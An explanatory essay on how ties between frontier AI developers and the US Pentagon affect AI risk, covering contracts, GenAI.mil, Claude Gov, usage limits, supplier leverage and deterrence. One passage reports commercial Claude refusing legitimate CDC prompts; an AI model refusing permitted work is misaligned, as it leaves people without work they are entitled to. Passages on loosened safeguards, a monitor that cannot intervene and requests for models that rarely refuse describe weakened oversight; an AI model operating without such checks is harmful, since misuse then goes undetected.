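# Do AI developers' ties with defence and government customers reduce or increase AI risk?

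## What ties AI developers to defence customers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. By the summer of 2025, all four companies had signed development agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

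People who study AI risk disagree about whether these ties reduce or increase it. Some expect the ties to strengthen democracies and give careful companies influence over how militaries use AI. Others expect a faster AI race, weaker checks on governments and looser safeguards. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where lawsuits have forced the release of contract documents and private emails.

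### The kinds of tie

The simplest tie is selling access to models. Since December 2025, Pentagon staff have used commercial models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work. Google Cloud (2025) announced Gemini as the first model on the platform and promised that the Pentagon's data would never train Google's public models. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reported that the portal is meant for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, while a contract dispute kept out Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon intends to use its version of ChatGPT for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

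GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users by 1 May 2026 (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These figures are a better measure of how many people use the platform than of how much they rely on it. The Pentagon counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, which is fewer than 80 per user. An unnamed official said that 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription matched four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

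Developers also adapt models for state work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public description of one example, Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The military's usage policy (a developer's rules on what its models may not be used for) is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Refusals by commercial models explain part of the demand for such versions. In 2025,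 commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Secret work needs separate computer networks. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". GenAI.mil is at level 5, for sensitive but unclassified data, while levels 6 and 7 hold classified material. Of the companies the Pentagon first picked for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic had models on classified networks before 2026, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's data and targeting platform, which uses commercial models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google had made its own deal with the Pentagon by late April 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements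 with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish how many of the eight already had permission to operate on those networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the long list by saying it was irresponsible to rely on any single partner.

AI developers can provide defence customers with staff as well as software. The government must clear a company before it can support classified projects, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Under OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 for classified networks, its engineers will work inside the military to help staff install and use its models. They may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that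 run US operations in a region or field of war.

Advice and training flow in both directions. The Pentagon plans a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operations staff, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The government may share threat intelligence, help to vet employees, harden data centres and run joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. One named threat is malicious distillation, in which a developer trains a rival model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer that accepts this government help gains protection it could hardly buy elsewhere, and so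 has a reason to stay on good terms with the state.

### The agreements of July 2025

The best-documented ties are four prototype agreements that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made, one each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Prototype agreements are flexible US defence contracts for developing and testing a new capability before the Pentagon buys it at scale. CDAO (2025) announced all four on 14 July 2025, although Breaking Defense (2025) had reported OpenAI's award a month earlier. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision.

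The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but its first commitments were far smaller. HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, lists $1,999,998 committed to OpenAI at signature, about one per cent of the maximum, and the same amount for Google. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the CDAO had vetted the four models for safety before the awards, the office instead described what the awards were for.

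Little more was public until September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers. It obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The papers cover the original deals and later amendments, and describe much more than buying software.

The Pentagon gets access to the companies' best language models, and prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The companies also brief officials on how their models perform, hold training sessions, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google is also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. In return, the companies get money and may also receive test datasets built around military tasks, briefings on missions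 and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI.

All four agreements provide for this exchange, which they call "information sharing". It goes beyond routine contact between buyer and seller in two ways. First, the companies agree to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI and to comment on its adoption plans, so they help their customer decide how much of their product it needs. Second, the military briefings are partly meant to inform the "development / release of technologies", so military needs can influence what the companies build and when they release it. There is no public record of how often either side has used these channels.

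"Risk forecasting" means that developers predict what dangers their own upcoming models may bring. According to the contracts, the Pentagon wants these forecasts because developers know what the next wave of models will look like, and a warning would help it "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts so far rest on thin evidence and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She called self-reporting a conflict of interest and asked for independent assessment instead. Her objection is a strong argument against replacing outside testing with forecasts, but a weaker one against using both, since nobody outside a developer sees an unfinished model unless the developer allows it. The contracts require the companies to give warnings, but The Intercept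 did not report what any warning contained or whether an official acted on one.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at the University of Cambridge, drew a harsher conclusion from the papers. She thinks the contracts cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later said they had set on autonomous weapons, because all four mention refining models for areas that include "autonomous systems". The phrase alone is not enough to support that conclusion, since it also covers supply drones and software agents. The government blacked out the passages that might show what the companies built.

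Those deletions are large. Later versions of the contracts add new deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", whose text is entirely redacted. The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

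One legible passage, in a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, is in dispute. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom refuse a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) presents evidence on both sides. The outlet had asked only for final, signed documents, nothing on the page marks the text as a draft, and both parties agreed to a version P00003 in a separate document of 6 February. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon had proposed the wording, but that the company rejected it and the final agreement left it out. A Pentagon spokesman also said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Neither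 has published the final text, and the government blacked out the matching section of the February agreement. By OpenAI's own account, then, the Pentagon did ask for a model that rarely refuses, but whether it got one remains unknown.

### The strategy memorandum of January 2026

Six months after the awards, the Pentagon changed its purchasing terms. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent its leadership a memorandum, issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to lead the effort, including GenAI.mil, Agent Network and Open Arsenal. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from campaign planning to the strike itself. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to show a first result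 to its intended users.

In the last of his instructions, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause allows the military to use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. In the same passage, Hegseth barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" and asked for benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days.

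He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and so "speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment. In AI research, the word means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If he meant it that way, he was accepting some unreliability in the models themselves. It can also mean agreement between departments, in which case he was making the much milder point that officials should not let internal disagreements delay them.

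Other passages need less interpretation. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Because the 30 days start at release, the rule limits the time for the Pentagon's own checks more directly than the time for a developer's pre-release tests. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with blockers to remove, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute, which may include internal safety rules. He ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but the unclassified text includes no measure of errors or accidents.

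Trump's memorandum of June 2026 put more emphasis on testing. It required AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", called for standard test methods within 120 days and ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It kept the demand for the most advanced models "without delay". Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable a system on which troops depend, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* traced that last rule to the dispute with Anthropic. So by mid-2026 official policy required both speed and assurance, and which of these officials put first when they conflict matters more than the wording of either document.

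### Four concepts behind the debate

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or take less care, because others may finish first. Suppose two developers each want three months to test a new model, but a large customer will buy whichever model arrives sooner. Each then has a reason to stop testing after one month, although both would prefer that neither hurried. Hegseth applied the same logic to states when he wrote of an "AI arms race" and of updating software faster than an enemy can adapt.

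States face a related trap, the security dilemma, when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and they respond in kind. For example, a country that fears raids on its coast might buy a thousand armed drones. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the drones will stay on the coast, so it buys two thousand. Both countries have then spent money without becoming safer.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or do them more harm than good. An island state, for example, might deter an invasion by storing enough anti-ship missiles to sink most of the invading fleet. The coastal drones are much the same kind of purchase. Whether a weapon calms or alarms a rival depends on what the rival believes about the buyer's intentions, and on whether the weapon would be as useful for attack as for defence. A language model that plans logistics,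 reads intercepts and writes code is useful for both purposes.

Power becomes concentrated when control over force, information or the economy shifts to fewer people, who answer to fewer others. A security ministry might need 500 clerks to read citizens' letters, and the minister knows that any of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If a model summarises the letters for five officials instead, the ministry can do more, and far fewer people are in a position to object. The concern extends to companies, because a government that depends on one developer's model gives that developer some control.

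### Chronology and the three questions

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies begin to use Claude |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov |
| June–July 2025 | The CDAO signs prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| 9 December 2025 | Google announces Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms and a 30-day rule for new models |
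| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI signs its agreement for classified networks |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies |
| 6 June 2026 | Trump issues his memorandum on AI in national security |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 | The Intercept reports on the contract papers |

Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one such designation on 27 August. But a federal appeals court in Washington, with one judge dissenting, upheld another made under a different law (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 25 September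 2026).

The disagreement over these ties involves three questions. The first is whether military contracts and urgency make developers and rival states build stronger AI sooner, or whether a lead held by democracies discourages others from trying to catch up. The second is whether the ties move control over force and information towards a few officials, a few companies, or institutions that voters can still hold to account. The third is how the ties affect safety. Government testers, threat intelligence and secure data centres could make the models more dependable, but a customer that wants fast delivery and few refusals could make them less so.

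## The case that suppliers gain influence over military AI

Anthropic and OpenAI justify supplying the US military in much the same way, by arguing that democracies need strong AI to defend themselves. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

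A separate argument is that armed forces will use AI in any case, so the people who built it should help them use it well. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its national security principles of July 2026, saying that democratic governments cannot govern AI responsibly without access to it and an understanding of its limits, and that developers can provide both. It conceded that powerful AI could concentrate power in any government's hands, and promised to help courts, lawmakers and auditors keep up.

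Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks to approve individual missions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military. His two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, cover broad areas of use. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and backed legislation on some of the riskiest military uses.

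When Anthropic announced its prototype agreement in July 2025, it treated its limits as a selling point, saying that safety testing and strict usage policies helped make Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive work. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Four channels of influence

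Suppliers can influence military AI most visibly through contracts. They can refuse to sign until the customer accepts limits, but a limit adds to existing law only if it forbids something the law allows. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks shows how much depends on the wording. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On its face, this ban would cover less if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, but in the wording it published, only the directive on autonomous weapons carries a date.

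A clause the two sides had added by 2 March 2026 goes further by forbidding deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought on the market. Amodei had pointed out that the law lets agencies buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so OpenAI appears to have won a limit stricter than the law. To enforce it, OpenAI must be able to discover a breach and be willing to end the contract, the remedy the company names.

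Technical safeguards depend less on the customer's promises. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) alongside it, and control where it runs. OpenAI keeps its military models in the cloud and off "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone, and says this rules out fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that cloud networks can still run automated decision systems, though operators can cut them off more easily.

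These safeguards work only while the supplier controls the running system and can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. Telling them apart is hard, because a request to summarise a year of phone records looks much the same whether the phone's owner is a foreign spy or a journalist in Ohio. The customer must also accept refusals, and the Pentagon's proposal for a model with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that it wants few of them.

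Developers can also influence officials through expert advice, because they know where their models fail. During three months of emails with the Pentagon's Emil Michael, Amodei wrote that his proposed limits came from understanding the models' "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. OpenAI hopes for broader influence. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), it said that joining the platform would let it "help shape the technical norms" for AI across government.

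A supplier's advice has influence only if an official with the authority to act on it is willing to listen. Anthropic (2025) tried to improve its chances of being heard by forming an 11-member advisory council, which includes a former acting defence secretary and a former chairman of the Senate subcommittee on defence spending. The council's role is to support industry standards and a "race to the top", but also to find new national security uses for AI, so its members have reasons to urge both caution and sales. Suppliers with good access can still be turned down. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept.

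Finally, a supplier can gain leverage by being hard to replace. Anthropic seemed to have plenty of this leverage in early 2026, when Claude was already in use on classified networks. On 24 February, Hegseth told the company's executives that the model had "exquisite capabilities", but also that he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. This leverage works only if the supplier's model is clearly better than the alternatives, or if switching is so slow and costly that the customer prefers to give way. Rivals can close the gap, and a customer can protect itself by signing several suppliers, as the Pentagon did in May.

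### The replacement argument

A common defence of military work is that if a careful firm refuses to supply the customer, a less careful one will. The argument rests on comparing the expected harm in the two cases. Military AI could do a great deal of harm in both, and the argument would still favour supplying if the careful firm's involvement reduced the total.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a careful developer asks for a limit on surveillance. There is a 50 per cent chance that the military accepts the limit and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it keeps to it. The limit therefore holds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Over the life of the contract, there would be 4 serious abuses if the limit held and 10 if it did not. If the developer supplies the model whatever the military decides, the expected number of abuses is:

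(0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × 10) = 8.2

A less careful replacement, without the limit, would lead to 12 abuses. Supplying therefore prevents 3.8 abuses on average, even though the limit will probably fail. Only 1.8 of those are due to the limit. The other 2 come from the assumption that the careful firm does less harm than its replacement even if the limit fails. If the replacement had better technical safeguards and would lead to only 8 abuses, refusing would result in slightly fewer abuses than supplying. The calculation also leaves out effects beyond the contract, such as a faster AI race.

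Events on 27 February 2026 support the first half of the argument, that if one developer refuses to supply the military, another will. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. xAI had already signed. Jeremy Lewin, a senior Trump administration official, said both companies had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

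It is harder to say whether the replacement was less careful. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, and criticised labs that relied mainly on usage policies. But Bloomberg observed that chief executive Sam Altman's first announcement did not go as far as Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. His promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" was close to what Pentagon policy already required.

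The argument that other firms would sell anyway is also weaker when every firm uses it. If there are four developers, each may be right that the other three would sell, but together they could deny the military a model or insist on the same limit. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer his terms to all AI companies, which would be a step towards a common standard, but that standard would add little if it were set at the level of the least demanding supplier.

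### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a firm, organisation or state that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A developer that dislikes how a military uses its model can likewise end the contract, or keep it and argue for different uses.

A supplier's threat to leave can strengthen its arguments to the military because officials then have something to lose by rejecting them. Suppose an official believes the supplier will leave with probability *p* if he rejects a limit. Let *L* be the harm to the military from losing the supplier, and *c* the harm from accepting the limit. He does better to accept the limit if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If everyone knows the supplier will never leave, *p* is zero and the official can safely ignore its complaints.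 Hirschman noticed a similar problem among American public officials, who were extremely reluctant to resign in protest.

A supplier's threat to leave also fails if leaving would do the customer little harm. Amodei promised to keep providing Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch. His offer protected troops from losing a tool in the middle of a war, but it also reduced *L*. It may have raised *p*, since a company that has planned its departure probably intends to leave.

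Carrying out the threat to walk away can also lead to more abuses. In the invented example, the military rejects the developer's limit half the time. If the developer walks away each time, the work goes to the less careful firm, and expected abuses rise from 8.2 to 9.2. The threat reduces expected abuses only if it raises the chance of acceptance from 50 per cent to more than about 68 per cent.

When some developers leave defence work, those that remain may push back less. Hirschman described this pattern in public schools and Nigeria's railways, where exit brought no improvement and voice was "fatally weakened" because the people who cared most about quality had left. If the most careful developers leave first, officials will hear mainly from companies with fewer objections.

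Hirschman later recalled that in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* he had generally treated exit as free and voice as costly. For a defence supplier, exit can be very expensive. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he would declare it a supply chain risk if it kept its limits on Claude. Anthropic says that this designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act, under which the government can require companies to put national defence first, to make Anthropic supply Claude without those limits. That would have removed the option of leaving, and with it any leverage from threatening to leave.

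### Objections and replies

Critics argue that suppliers adapt to the customer more than the customer adapts to them. In June 2025, OpenAI promised that all uses under its Pentagon pilot would comply with its usage policies. Eight months later it was offering ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for "all lawful uses". In February 2026 it ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Its July principles allow some targeting work, under closer scrutiny, and do not require a human decision on every action by a weapon system. OpenAI says the two positions are consistent. Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions.

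Defenders can reply that a supplier should give way on minor rules to protect the few that matter, and that rules written for the public may not suit trained intelligence analysts. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits despite the Pentagon's threats, which is good evidence that a supplier can stop making concessions. It is weaker evidence of influence, because a company can hold to its principles without changing what the military does.

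A second objection is that nobody outside the military can check whether limits are followed on secret networks. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

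OpenAI has two answers to the problem of secrecy. The first is to run its own classifiers in the cloud. It says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits, with security-cleared staff as a further check. Yet its July principles accept that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". The second is to help public bodies do the checking. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and product credits, along with trials of tools for examining AI-assisted decisions. These bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings. This is the better answer because inspectors can have legal access that a supplier lacks, but it works only if governments let them use that access.

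The third objection is that participation lends legitimacy. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that taking military money makes close ties between researchers and armed forces seem normal and draws researchers further into weapons development. They start from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. They recommend refusing such work where possible and organising against it, as Google employees did in 2018 when they pressed the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which developed image analysis for military drones.

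Supporters of defence work can also cite Google's withdrawal from Maven, since the Pentagon continued the project and Google later returned to military AI. OpenAI adds that decisions about force belong to governments that answer to their publics, so helping a democracy carry them out is legitimate in itself. The less the public can learn about what its government is doing, the weaker this argument is. It also does not address whether a careful firm's reputation makes voters and legislators less likely to demand limits of their own.

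### Premises that evidence could test

The objection about legitimacy is partly moral, so contract records could not settle it. Researchers could test the claims that the rest of the case for influence depends on, although secrecy makes some of the evidence hard to get.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Another firm would supply if this one refused | How long the customer takes to switch, and how well the new model does the same work |
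| The replacement would be less careful | The two firms' contract limits, safeguards and records of abuse in similar work |
| Customers accept limits stricter than the law | Signed contracts, read beside the laws and directives in force |
| Customers keep to those limits | Usage logs and inspectors' findings |
| Officials act on suppliers' advice | Deployments that officials delayed, changed or cancelled after a warning |
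| A threat to leave wins concessions | Successive contract drafts from before and after the threat |
| Suppliers hold their position over time | Changes in usage policies at firms with and without defence customers |

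## The case that supplying democracies deters their rivals

Supporters of defence work also argue that if democracies have the best AI, authoritarian states are less likely to attack them and less able to dominate the world. This argument would hold even if suppliers had no influence over how militaries use the models they buy.

### A coalition with a lead

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is one of two works from 2024 that Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, credits with doing most to spread the idea of racing China to the most powerful AI. The essay proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use this advantage to gain "robust military superiority", and would offer a share in AI's benefits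 to countries that backed it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing with a stronger enemy. At best, Amodei wrote, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

The other is *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years, or perhaps even months, could then be decisive. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, explained in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* how such a small lead might grow. The first developer to automate AI research would use its AI to build better AI, which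 would speed up the research again. Aschenbrenner thinks China could compete by building more power plants than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He concluded that American AI labs have a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Nuclear weapons already discourage attacks on the countries that have them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explained why he would not rely on them. A much stronger AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. A conqueror might also use surveillance and propaganda, so that no single moment would justify a nuclear response. Amodei was unsure that any of this is feasible, but thought the stakes too high to assume it isn't. He added that drones and cyber defences would protect a country only if the AI behind them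 was about as good as the attacker's. He therefore supports arming democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits".

Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, made a simpler argument in an essay republished by Pirate Wires. He thinks that developers who restrict American use of AI give the Chinese Communist Party an advantage, and so make the tyranny they fear more likely. He compares them to people who questioned the morality of building nuclear weapons and backed policies that, in his view, weakened America and abandoned millions of people behind the Iron Curtain. Palantir makes money from military AI, which is a reason to check his argument but not to reject it. The history supports him less than he suggests, because the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe between 1945 and 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power.

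### How AI could deter an attack

Suppose that a government is considering an invasion. It thinks the invasion would succeed with probability *p*. Success would be worth *V*, the war would cost *C* whether or not it succeeded, and staying at peace is worth *R*. The government does better to invade if:

*p* × *V* − *C* > *R*

Deterrence by denial works by lowering *p*. If an island fears invasion by sea, good AI could help its allies search satellite images faster, spot the ships while they are still loading, send drones against them and restart hacked power stations. For example, with invented values of 100 for *V*, 30 for *C* and 0 for *R*, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.25 turns an expected gain of 20 into a loss of 5. Amodei names Ukraine and Taiwan as the democracies most in need of this kind of help.

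Denial is the most modest argument for supplying AI, and probably the soundest. It can work even if the attacker's AI is just as good, because the defenders' AI only has to be good enough to make the landing fail. The threat is also easy to believe, because a country under attack has every reason to defend itself.

Deterrence by punishment raises *C*. The defender threatens to retaliate so painfully that even a successful attack would not be worth it. AI could help plan the retaliation or protect the forces that would carry it out. It might help most by identifying the attacker, because it is hard to threaten an attacker who cannot be identified. The political scientist Karl Mueller discussed this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He was writing about attacks on projects to build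 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. A missile strike on such a project would be obvious, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might not be.

Mueller's third approach is reassurance, which raises *R*. A state that expects to be safe and to prosper without fighting has less reason to fight. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits is one form of reassurance, as are transparency and agreements to share technology.

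Evidence that better technology deters is hard to find, because governments that decide against war seldom explain why. Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, nearly all of which the defenders shot down. These cases show that superior technology wins battles, but not that it prevents them, since Iraq refused to leave Kuwait even with the coalition's army at the border, and Iran launched its missiles anyway.

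### Spending the lead on safety

A lead might also make AI development safer, because a developer that is well ahead can pause for testing without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wrote that democracies could give up part of their lead during the most dangerous period, for example by delaying for six months or by moving computing power from new capabilities to safety research. A six-month delay would leave them 18 months ahead if they had a two-year lead, but four months behind if their lead were only two months.

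Amodei made the same argument in 2026, but in his version the buffer comes from denying China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years. Military contracts do little to create that buffer, since the Pentagon's first commitments under its 2025 agreements were tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Government help against theft could matter much more, because a rival that steals a model catches up at once. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American labs was so weak that China could easily infiltrate them. The security partnerships that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may therefore do more to preserve a lead than any sale to the military.

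A lead over rival countries does not guarantee that anyone will use it to improve safety. Hegseth's instruction that "speed wins" suggests that a Pentagon with a two-year lead might try to extend it instead. American developers also compete with each other, and a company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of another American lab. Amodei proposes to address this with a common legal framework for developers in democracies, but he concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected both that and the chip controls on which his buffer depends.

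### Hidden capabilities and early attacks

A weapon deters only those who know about it and believe that it works. Rivals can count warships and missile silos by satellite, but they cannot see what a model on a classified network can do. Governments can show some of what their AI can do by using it in exercises or in war. However, demonstrating a cyberattack reveals the vulnerability it exploits, which the target can then fix. Deterrence by denial is least affected, because rivals can see drones and missile batteries even if they cannot see the software that directs them.

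Secrecy can also make a rival too fearful. Mueller argued that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of its real abilities. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks its enemy will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argued that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagreed, because he expects speed to make companies and states cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and the blacked-out contracts of 2025 and 2026 suggest that military work is more likely to bring speed than openness.

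The hypothetical invasion shows how a lead can cause the attack it was meant to prevent. Better defences had made invading worth −5, compared with 0 for staying at peace. Suppose the rival now believes that the coalition's AI will leave it defenceless within a year, so that waiting is worth −40. Attacking is still a bad option, but it is now better than waiting. The coalition's AI has lowered *p*, as intended, but has lowered *R* by much more.

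Aschenbrenner accepts that this danger is real. He wrote that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least at first, and that states would want to disable each other's data centres before one of them gained a permanent lead. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons, in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. But the United States would be making that promise when it had become strong enough to break it without consequences, which is when the promise would be least reliable.

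### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence, based on the threat of early attack. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in reply. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, MAIM is probably the most widely discussed proposal for keeping an AI race stable.

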